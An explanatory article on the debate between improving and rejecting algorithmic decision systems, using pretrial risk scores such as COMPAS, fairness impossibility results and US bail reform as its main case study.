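# Improving AI systems or rejecting them: the dispute over technical fixes in AI accountability research

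## What the two sides disagree about

AI accountability researchers study how automated systems treat the people they judge, and how those people, or others acting for them, can find mistakes and get them corrected. The systems range from scores that courts consult before a trial to software that sorts job applications. Much of the research produces technical fixes, which change a system or its testing but not its purpose or owner. Reformers think this work is worth doing, and many of them also support outright bans on some systems. Structural critics argue that improving a system is not enough, because the harm comes from its purpose, the institution that runs it or the distribution of power around it. Many researchers have argued on both sides at different times, so the labels describe individual works more reliably than the people who wrote them.

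The bluntest version of the critics' case is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019). It imagines a company whose software looks for people over 60 with few social ties. Drones collect them, and a plant grinds them into food. The authors write as researchers helping the company meet the standards of fairness, accountability and transparency, which gave their field its name at the time.

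The satirical paper "A Mulching Proposal" applies technical fixes to an imaginary system that selects elderly people to be killed and turned into food. A test on 900 photographs shows that the software tags 44.6 per cent of white men who are not transgender and smaller shares of every other group, down to 0.7 per cent of non-binary Pacific Islanders. After engineers gather data on 3,000 more people, the rate for those white men stays the same and every other group's rises to between 41 and 57 per cent. The system is now much fairer by the usual standard, but it also kills many more people. The engineers add accountability by giving a selected person ten seconds to object to the drone and the family 30 days to appeal afterwards. They add transparency by having the drone list the variables behind its decision, including the number of Christmas cards that relatives sent. Near the end, an imaginary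 critic objects that the problem may simply be "that they're making people into sausage".

The joke works because nobody would defend that machine's purpose, but for the same reason it settles little. Many people do defend the purposes of courts, hospitals and welfare offices, and some of the harm done by the software used there comes from plain error. The two sides disagree about whether fixing such a system makes life better for the people it is used to judge or mostly makes the system easier to keep.

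*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which again has Keyes and Hutson among its authors, extends the joke to large language models and "pluralistic alignment", the attempt to make these models reflect the differing values of many communities. The paper's fictional company chooses its victims according to the local values of each of 32 communities. In a serious footnote, the authors write that they do not think all alignment work is evil, but they doubt that treating values as a technical problem is enough if it lets a technology go on doing harm.

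### Fixes and error rates

Technical fixes come in three kinds, and the mulching company received all three. An audit, such as the one using 900 photographs, tests a system against stated criteria. The system's maker can run the audit (first-party), as can a contractor the maker pays (second-party) or outsiders with no contract (third-party). Explainability covers methods and model designs meant to show why a system gave a particular output. The drone's list of variables is one such explanation. Bias mitigation means changing the data, the training or the decision threshold to shrink measured differences between groups. The 3,000 extra records were added for this purpose.

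The differences in question are often differences in error rates, and the arithmetic behind them is short. Suppose a lender's software looks at 100 applicants and flags the ones it expects to default. Of the 100, 20 would default and 80 would repay, so the base rate (how common the predicted outcome is in the group) is 20 per cent. The software flags 25 people. The four possible results make up what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

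| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) |

The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged but are. Here, that is 10 of the 80 applicants who would repay, or 12.5 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 60 per cent. An applicant who would repay has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a loan officer reviewing a flagged file wants to know the precision, which here means that two in five flags are wrong.

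Which error matters more depends on the setting. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares a résumé screen with a criminal court. An employer whose screen passes a weak candidate wastes a little time on an interview, whereas a defendant whom a court's risk tool wrongly marks as dangerous stays locked up.

Equal error rates also don't show how they were made equal. A lender with a higher false positive rate for women than for men can close the gap by refusing fewer creditworthy women or by refusing more creditworthy men. The mulching engineers closed theirs by tagging more people from the other groups. If nobody should be mulched, every tag is a false positive, but a table of error rates can't show this because it is calculated from somebody's definition of a correct tag.

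### From a workshop to a field

The research community took shape around a one-day workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014, which Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The workshop responded to a White House review of big data that had called that year for more technical expertise to stop discrimination. NeurIPS's page for the workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, lists its questions: how to keep a classifier accurate while removing discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, how to make models that people can interpret, and how to test existing models for compliance with a policy. The list does not include whether to build a given classifier. Cathy O'Neil, who attended, recalled in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on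 her mathbabe blog, that when she left her job in 2011 to study such questions she knew of nobody else paying attention to them.

By February 2018 the workshop had grown into a conference, now called ACM FAccT, at New York University. The organisers expected more than 450 people, and the programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers. Funders included Google, Facebook Research and foundations. One best-paper award went to a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and another to a case study of a risk model for child-protection hotline calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Two years later the organisers added tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and separate sessions for criticism of the field's blind spots and omissions, according to an attendee's report, *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020).

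### Whether to build at all

In 2018 Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum published an essay that called the effort to "solve" bias a seductive diversion. Weinberg (2022) takes three objections from the essay in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 critical works. The first is that treating bias as a computational matter hides its social causes. The second is that correcting bias can draw the people it was supposed to help further into surveillance. The third is that the fixation on bias distracts from larger matters, such as the gap between automation's burden on society and the profit its owners make.

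Selbst and colleagues did fairness research themselves, and they called most of the field's individual papers excellent on their own terms. They objected to abstraction, the programmer's habit of treating a model with its inputs and outputs as the whole system. They argued that fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, and that a model is only one part of those. They named five traps, and bail illustrates several of them.

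The framing trap is to leave out a part of the system on which fairness depends. A vendor may promise that a bail score, used with certain thresholds, will keep racial disparity below some percentage. But judges follow such scores only some of the time, and may depart from them more often for some defendants than for others, in which case the disparity could exceed the promised limit. The portability trap is to carry a tool into a setting it does not fit, which can happen even between one court district and the next. The formalism trap is to expect a formula to capture fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and remains open to political argument. Under American employment law, for example, firing a worker because of race is illegal, while firing the same worker for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a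 tool changes the institution around it. A score that measures only the risk of reoffending may lead judges to give that risk more weight at sentencing than rehabilitation or any other purpose of punishment. The solutionism trap is to overlook that the best answer may involve no technology.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", a much-cited critique by Selbst and colleagues, is partly a case for improving AI systems. Of the five traps it describes, only solutionism is directly an argument against building a system. The other four (framing, portability, formalism and ripple effects) can equally be reasons to design more carefully, for example by considering how a judge uses a risk score as well as the score itself. Much of the paper's advice is about this kind of careful design.

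The law professor Frank Pasquale named the two sides later in 2019, in *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, an essay for the LPE Project, a group of scholars who study law and political economy. In his account, "first wave" researchers try to improve existing systems. "Second wave" critics ask whether anyone should use them at all and, if so, who gets to govern them. For instance, first-wave researchers try to make facial recognition work equally well on minority faces, while second-wave critics ask whether it should be banned. Pasquale quoted Powles and Nissenbaum's question, "Which systems really deserve to be built?" He expected the same division over lending apps. Anti-bias rules might bring more people into the credit market, but some app loans in Kenya cost as much as 100 per cent a year, and borrowing on those terms may not help them.

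Pasquale called the two waves "largely complementary" because first-wave work had exposed clear faults and raised public awareness, while second-wave work had slowed deployment enough to give reformers time. But he expected clashes between those who want to improve the computational evaluation of people and those open to ending it. Others already saw such a clash. In December 2019 the news site Axios published *A tug-of-war over biased AI*, which described a critical split between "bias-fixers" and "bias-blockers", with the fixers' view still the orthodoxy.

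### What the critics claim

Critics often treat three claims as one: that technical fixes miss the main harm, that they legitimise harmful systems, and that they displace stronger remedies. Each claim needs its own evidence, and in a given case one can be true without the others.

Weinberg uses an example from Overdorf and colleagues to illustrate how a fairness metric can miss the harm. Uber could satisfy such a metric by giving drivers of every race and sex the same chance of finding passengers and similar pay, while its matching algorithm continued to hold down pay for all of them. The claim gains support when a measured gap closes but the outcome people complained of (low pay, time in jail, police stops) stays the same, and it loses support when that outcome also improves.

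Some of the disagreement is about where a harm begins. In 2020 a program that sharpened blurred photographs turned non-white faces, including Barack Obama's, into white ones. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, explained on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and hundreds of people joined the argument that followed. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, observes that this kind of explanation can be used to criticise AI or to excuse it, because it places the source of the problem outside the system and therefore out of scope. Measurement cannot settle other parts of the dispute. Someone who thinks it is wrong to jail people on the basis of a prediction has no reason to change their mind when the prediction improves.

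Critics most fear legitimation, in which a fix makes a harmful system look acceptable, so that it lasts longer or spreads. Keyes and colleagues have their imaginary critic accuse them of giving the company a "stamp of scientific approval". Legitimation through a weak or narrow audit is usually called audit-washing. *Equity Bias* (2026) makes the same charge, arguing that fairness becomes a checkbox. Its example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to predict school-leavers' grades during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials defended the algorithm as fair and objective while it marked down pupils from poorer schools. The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody had first repaired the algorithm, and talk of objectivity did not protect it for long once pupils protested.

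The insurance industry provides an older and better precedent. Weinberg, drawing on the work of the historian Rodrigo Ochigame, describes how American insurers responded to civil rights and feminist campaigners who objected to pricing by risk group. The industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex technical matter, and the argument moved from whether to classify people to whether the classifications were accurate. This is evidence that technical talk of fairness can protect a practice from criticism, though in this case the talk came from the industry rather than from outside researchers. Showing that an outside researcher's fix has the same effect would require cases where officials were ready to drop a system but kept it, citing the fix, or where agencies bought a corrected system after refusing the original. A system's survival after a fix proves little, since many systems survive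 without one. Evidence for the other side would be systems that ended sooner because someone had audited them.

Displacement is the claim that work on fixes draws money, attention and political will away from stronger remedies. Weinberg cites Ben Green's argument that more accurate pretrial scores reduce the will to end cash bail, and the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has made a similar argument against relying on audits. The closest thing to data is *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which classified the conference's 224 papers from 2018 to 2021. It found an outsized focus on machine learning and on quantitative fairness, "displacing discussions about broader AI policy and governance". The count shows that the field is lopsided, but it doesn't show that the missing governance papers would otherwise have been written, much less that any law suffered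 for the lack of them. Laufer and colleagues also surveyed the community, but only 60 of the 918 people they wrote to replied.

The claim that technical fixes displace efforts to reject AI systems is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened without those fixes. The strongest evidence would be a bill for a ban that its sponsors replaced with an audit requirement, or a funder that moved its grants from campaigning to metrics. If audits and bans tend to occur in the same places, one after the other, that would count against the claim.

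### What reformers reply

Defenders of technical fixes reply that fixes reduce harm now, for people who have to live with the present system however long the campaign against it takes. This defense holds only if fewer people suffer the harm once the corrected system is in use. A narrower gap between groups on a test set does not show this, because a system can treat groups more equally and still harm people, as the mulching tables illustrate. Nor does a fairness guarantee for a risk score, if the guarantee no longer holds when a judge ignores the score.

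Reformers also say that audits supply the evidence for bans. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which technical expertise helped to stop a planned algorithm. The American immigration agency ICE wanted to use it to judge whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. A group of computing scholars wrote in a letter that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of such traits, and the agency later abandoned the plan. The case fits the reformers' argument, although the scholars were giving an expert opinion, with no system to audit, and the order of events does not prove that their letter caused the agency to change course.

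Abebe and colleagues also report the best argument against their own example. The criminologist Kevin Haggerty noticed that opponents of surveillance cameras had argued that the cameras did not work. He wondered whether those critics would be thrilled if the cameras did, and thought such arguments helped drive the systems towards greater capacity. An audit that finds errors can therefore support a ban or lead to a better product. To tell which happened, one would check whether legislators cited the audit when they voted for a ban, or whether the maker corrected the errors and the campaign lost its argument.

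Rejecting the software also raises the question of what would replace it. Often the replacement is a person, and people are biased too; Selbst and colleagues grant that judges' unaided decisions about release are open to bias throughout. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted by Axios, argued in 2019 that discrimination by algorithm is easier to discover and correct than discrimination by people. Testing this would mean comparing real decisions made with and without the tool in the same courts or offices. His argument would be weaker if officials used the tool to discriminate in new ways, by overriding it for some people and not for others, or if outsiders could not inspect it. O'Neil, by then an auditor of algorithms, told Axios that citizens had no power to examine systems that private companies run for profit. Software and unaided judgement are also not always the only options. A county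 that ends cash bail, for example, has fewer release decisions to make by either method.

Finally, reformers say that stronger measures may be politically out of reach. Weinberg opposes this argument but accepts part of its premise. Scholars have spent decades setting out alternatives to much of the American criminal legal system, and she says governments have not adopted them because they threaten the existing order. Failed bills and repealed bans support the reformers' argument, while bans that pass weaken it, as do sudden shifts in public opinion. Zajko, writing in 2020 after the police killing of George Floyd, describes one such shift, in which proposals to defund or disband police forces went from radical aspiration to real possibility. If the displacement claim is right and technical fixes reduce the will for stronger measures, then the fixes are part of the reason those measures are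 out of reach, and reformers cannot use that to justify the fixes.

### Computing as an ally of larger change

Abebe and colleagues try to take the critics seriously without giving up technical work. They reject the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself, and they accept that a modest fix may take the place of a larger one. For example, colleges might equalise admissions across groups while the high schools in poor neighbourhoods stay bad. They then describe four roles in which computing can serve people who want fundamental change, and a danger in each.

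Researchers can use computing as a diagnostic, to measure a problem rather than solve it. Abebe and colleagues think such work is less likely to replace reform than direct improvements are. If they are right, the displacement claim applies more strongly to bias mitigation than to audits. The danger is that people start to treat the measure as a target. American regulators treat a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of another's as strong evidence of discrimination, and some employers now aim for that ratio and neglect other kinds of bias.

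When computing is used as a formaliser, people have to state what they want. A government that gives subsidies to families at risk of a financial shock might try to minimise the number of families in trouble or to protect the family that is worst off. Both goals sound reasonable, but in some cases they would put households in the opposite order for help. Having to choose between them makes the politics of the decision visible, unless the designers choose without disclosing it or settle for whatever data are cheapest.

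Computing as rebuttal means using technical work to show what no system can do. For example, when two groups have different base rates, any well-calibrated risk score (one where a score of 30 per cent means a 30 per cent chance in both groups) must produce different error rates for them, and a better algorithm cannot avoid this. Haggerty's worry applies here, since people may hear "it does not work" as a request to make it work.

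The last role is called synecdoche, after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Abebe and colleagues judge that Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, a book about poverty, drew more attention because it was also about algorithms. The risk is that readers become angry at the algorithm and leave poverty policy unchanged.

Some technical researchers still hold something like this middle position. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis from June 2026, argues that fairness work must be both statistically robust and "structurally aware", and that adjusting a system's outputs cannot secure fairness on its own. Other researchers still argue for outright refusal. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review that compares software engineering with the human sciences, counts seven studies arguing that some technologies, such as surveillance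 systems, cannot be made fair, and ten arguing that fairness practices reproduce the hierarchies they claim to address.

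## Pretrial risk scores in the United States

Police in the United States arrest more than 10 million people a year. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision, set cash bail (money the defendant deposits and loses if they don't return) or order detention. The judge is supposed to consider whether the defendant is likely to return to court and, in most states, whether they are likely to commit a crime before trial. Guilt is not supposed to matter, because no court has reached a verdict. Waiting in jail raises the chance of a conviction and lowers the chance of having a job afterwards. Cash bail can also keep low-risk defendants in jail because they cannot pay, while riskier defendants with savings go home.

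A pretrial risk score is a numerical forecast of whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. It is different from police software that predicts crime by place. Developers use the records of past defendants to weight facts by how strongly they were associated with missed court dates or new arrests. Many campaigners against cash bail promoted the scores, hoping that judges would stop requiring money from defendants with low scores. The score was therefore itself a technical fix for a long-standing decision that judges continued to make, and researchers later proposed further fixes to the score.

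The best-known score is COMPAS, made by Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. It draws on more than 130 questions, some of which staff answer from official records. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants completed the assessment within a day of entering jail. The software gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, violence and missing court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The judge sees the scores but is free to ignore them.

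### Two readings of the Broward County data

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which argued that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The article compared two people from Broward County. Brisha Borden, a black teenager, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white man with earlier convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted about $86 worth of tools. COMPAS rated Borden the higher risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

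Because two cases are weak evidence, the reporters also tested the score on everyone they could trace, using a method described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The county sheriff released the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. To calculate error rates, they used 7,214 people and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

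| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. The score was also not very accurate for anyone. It ranked the risks of two randomly chosen defendants correctly about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In its own research, Northpointe described 70 per cent as the usual threshold for a satisfactory tool.

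In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe reanalysed the data and "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. The company pointed to precision, the last row of the table, which was about the same for both races. It called the gap in false positives "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ.

The data had a flaw that neither side noticed at the time. ProPublica excluded people it had followed for less than two years, but kept those who had already reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found 998 people wrongly kept in this way. Without them, the overall rate of reoffending falls from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. Precision also falls, which means that a COMPAS flag was wrong more often than either ProPublica or Northpointe had reported. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people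 who did not reoffend, so the error does not affect ProPublica's main finding.

### Why both could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were each quoting a correct figure, and the two figures are tied together by arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the connection as a single equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the precision, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of future reoffenders the score misses.

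The equation follows from counting. Of N defendants, pN will reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1−FNR) of them, where FNR is the share it misses. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the score's precision, so a precision of 60 per cent means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1−p)N, the number of people who will not reoffend, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels.

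Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups, but 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other will reoffend.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

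Both groups are treated the same way, and a flag is equally likely to be correct in either. Even so, a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in the second. The first group has more correct flags, so it also has more wrong ones, which are spread among fewer harmless people.

Broward County fits the pattern. If its black defendants had reoffended at the white rate of 39 per cent, and precision and the share of missed cases had stayed the same, their false positive rate would have been about 27 per cent instead of 45, according to the equation. Most of the gap ProPublica found therefore comes from the difference in base rates. But the base rates count arrests, so they reflect where police look for crime as well as who commits it.

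Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result that does not depend on the cutoff between low and high risk. They considered three conditions: the score is well calibrated for both groups, people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do people who will not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as a computer's.

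Unequal false positive rates matter because a flag can affect how a person is treated. Chouldechova analyzed a simple rule that gives everyone who is flagged the same extra penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between two groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If a flag in Broward County had meant 30 more days in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would have served about six days more on average than white defendants.

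After these proofs, no engineer could promise a version of COMPAS that met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards of fairness. A court could still choose between the standards. For example, it could flag black defendants only at a higher score to lower their false positive rate. But defendants with the same risk would then be treated differently by race, which American discrimination law often forbids. Amsterdam's officials later faced the same trade-off with welfare data. The proofs also changed the argument, because a gap that no score can avoid is a poor reason to prefer one score to another, though it may be a reason to ask what the scores are for.

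### A simulation of bail in New York

The Broward figures show how COMPAS scored two groups, but not whether judges did any better on their own. The reformers' best evidence makes that comparison. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model on some of the cases and tested it on others. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the model predicted that risk. The paper calls missing court "crime" for convenience, and later accounts of its results often leave out this definition.

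The judges released nearly half (48.5 per cent) of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released then missed court. To test whether the judges had misjudged the risk or were simply lenient, the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones, who saw similar cases because the court calendar assigned them more or less at random. The extra defendants whom strict judges jailed came from all levels of risk. If the judges had ranked defendants well, these would have been the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed 13 percentage points more defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 per cent. By jailing defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points.

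The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model's ranking replaces the judges' decisions altogether. In the version published in 2018, missed court dates fall by 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population falls by 41.9 per cent with no more missed court dates. The researchers could also adjust the ranking to reduce the share of black and Hispanic people in jail. A test on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties gave similar results.

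The simulation released some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But judges may have seen something that was not in the file, such as a family in the courtroom or a threat. The comparison of strict and lenient judges does not need this assumption, and the simulated gains remained under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges had seen. The other large assumption is that courts would always follow the ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues said that they were measuring possible gains, and that judges in real courts would use such a tool as advice and might not follow it.

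Later work supports the claim that people predict badly. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct before trial, according to Courthouse News. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had found in 2018 that ordinary people could predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people in the three other datasets they tried. The gap was widest when participants did not learn after each guess whether it had been right, which judges seldom learn either. The law professor Christopher Slobogin calls American pretrial detention "a travesty", but in a 2023 paper he argued for risk scores on these grounds, with evidence that a reform based on the scores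 would lower detention without racially disparate results.

### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of the bail decision in 2011. Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges set bail differently after the change, but only slightly more defendants got out of jail, partly because some of those no longer required to post bail would have paid it anyway. According to The Intercept (2020), the share released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site. Missed court dates and new crimes rose along with the releases. Racial disparities in detention did not change once Stevenson accounted for different trends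 across the state.

Virginia's courts use risk scores at sentencing, after a conviction, so the evidence from there applies to bail only by analogy, but it is the most detailed record of how judges use such scores. In the early 2000s the state began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies to keep many low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below it, whom the guidelines recommended for an alternative to prison, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and had sentences about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, but judges followed fewer than half of those for an alternative. Lighter sentences for low scorers were offset by harsher ones for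 high scorers, and overall incarceration for these offences did not change. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of the failure. Young people reoffend more, and nearly every risk score weights youth heavily, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Virginia judges continued to do so, and the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the score. Stevenson and Doleac concluded that some of what earlier research, including the New York simulation, counted as bad prediction by judges may have been deliberate leniency. They expected judges to be similarly reluctant to jail young people at bail hearings.

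This is a serious problem for the gains the simulation predicts, which depend on judges following the ranking. A state that forced judges to follow it would lock up more teenagers. If judges keep their discretion, the gains shrink, as they did in both states. In the journal version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) reported no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. A better ranking may well exist, as the simulation suggests, but no legislature has a way to adopt it without relying on judges to apply it.

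Judges' discretion can also widen racial disparities. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in these disparities across Virginia as a whole, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. Judges can also respond to scores differently depending on a defendant's wealth. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about fictional defendants, sometimes with a risk estimate attached. Adding the estimate lowered the chance of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent and raised it for poor ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. Testing the score alone could not have revealed this effect, because it came from how judges used the score.

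Politics may explain some of the judges' behaviour. According to the American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018), Stevenson and Doleac blamed systems of judicial selection in Kentucky and Virginia that reward judges for looking tough on crime. A judge may lose the job for releasing someone who then commits a murder, but is rarely criticised for jailing a harmless person. A low score can help protect a nervous judge from blame. Stevenson and Doleac suggest this is one reason Virginia's sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the state introduced a score meant to permit longer ones.

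The scores also give judges cover to punish. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that in pretrial hearings they cited the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions they had other reasons to make, including heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. The scores made a decision to punish more acceptable, which is closer to direct evidence of legitimation than most critics have. But interviews cannot show how many defendants would have been released if the judge had had no score to cite.

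### The case against predicting at all

A better score would answer some of these complaints, but the structural critique of pretrial scores is meant to hold even for a perfect one. Green (2022) considers such a score in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. It would have no false positives, which would answer ProPublica's objection, and every flag would be correct, which would meet Northpointe's standard. But black defendants in the United States do reoffend at higher rates, which Green attributes to past and present discrimination and not only to biased arrest records. Courts using the perfect score would therefore still jail a larger share of them. In Green's view, this would punish people for the conditions they were made to live in, while looking fair.

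Green calls the usual approach "formal" fairness because it is limited to the moment of decision. "Substantive" fairness covers what comes before and after it. Before the decision, a government can reduce differences in risk through measures such as schooling, welfare and housing, all of which have lowered crime. Afterward, it can make a high score less harmful by detaining fewer people or offering help. If nobody lost their freedom over a high score, unequal error rates would matter much less. Algorithms have a smaller part in this, such as finding old criminal records that a state can clear. Green's argument is strong against the view that equal error rates are enough. It is less useful to a judge who has to decide dozens of cases now and cannot provide defendants with housing, and Green's measures for reducing risk would take years to change base rates.

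Chelsea Barabas and colleagues had made a more practical version of the argument in *Interventions over Predictions* (2018). They thought the debate over bias and accuracy had neglected what the scores were for. A score estimates a defendant's risk of missing court without identifying the cause, which leaves the judge with few options except jail or bail. Barabas and colleagues wanted researchers to look for causes and test remedies, such as reminders for people who forget their court dates and childcare for those who have none. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported in 2020 that, in experiments in New York City, a clearer summons form and text messages reduced missed court dates for minor offences by between 13 and 21 per cent. This reduction required no one to be jailed and was not far below the gain in the New York simulation, although the defendants were different.

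Civil rights groups brought the critique into politics. In July 2018 more than 100 organisations signed a statement, coordinated by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, that opposed pretrial risk scores and called for an end to cash bail. The signatories, who included some of the country's leading opponents of scores, also set conditions for places that used them anyway. They said, for instance, that a score should never recommend detention and that outsiders should be able to audit it.

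In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson challenged the critics by arguing that any prediction uses the past to guess at the future, so it will reproduce past inequality. This is as true of a judge's hunch as of COMPAS, so dropping the algorithm does not solve the problem if judges still base their decisions on predictions. Like Green and Barabas, Mayson wanted courts to respond to high risk with support where they could, and to rethink how far prediction should decide who goes to jail. Her argument counters a return to unaided judgement, but it does not apply to laws that remove prediction from the decision, which some states were already considering when she wrote.

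### Bail reform with and without scores

New York's law took effect in January 2020. It ended cash bail for most people charged with nonviolent offences and released them regardless of risk, so risk scores were largely irrelevant in those cases. Yale Scientific cited a forecast that the number of people in jail before trial could fall by 43 per cent, slightly more than Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm had achieved in simulation. Legislators have since narrowed the law several times.

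A month later, in February 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit organisation that had promoted risk scores for years as a replacement for cash bail, announced that they could no longer be part of its solution. It said the scores rest on data shaped by racism in policing and the courts, and deepen existing inequality. The institute had accepted the structural critique and applied it to every score, however well made, rather than responding to a newly discovered fault in a particular tool.

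California offers the closest thing to a test of the displacement claim. In 2018 the state passed a law to replace cash bail with a system built around risk scores. The bail industry forced a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 per cent of voters rejected the law. Human Rights Watch, which wanted to end cash bail, had also campaigned against the law because of the scores. The technical fix did get in the way of a larger reform here, but by splitting the reform's supporters rather than making them complacent. It is impossible to say how much the split mattered, because the bail industry was also spending heavily against the law.

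Illinois went further than either state and on 18 September 2023 became the first to abolish cash bail entirely. Prosecutors who want to keep someone in jail must now ask for a hearing and show that the person is dangerous or likely to flee. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago, reviewing the first year, found that jail populations had fallen by about 14 per cent in Cook County and other urban counties and by about 25 per cent in rural ones. The share of defendants for whom courts issued a warrant after a missed date fell from 17 to 15 per cent, although the law's opponents had predicted a surge in missed dates. Other things changed in Illinois over the same period, so the law may not account for all of the fall in jail populations.

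Judges in Illinois still make predictions, however. At a detention hearing they must decide whether a defendant is dangerous, and the law allows risk scores as long as they are not the only basis for keeping the person in jail. The defence is entitled to see how the score works and to challenge it. So the state that did most to meet the critics' demands kept the reformers' tool, in a smaller role and with some of the safeguards that the civil rights groups had asked for in 2018. The courts' use of scores for years beforehand did not prevent the change.

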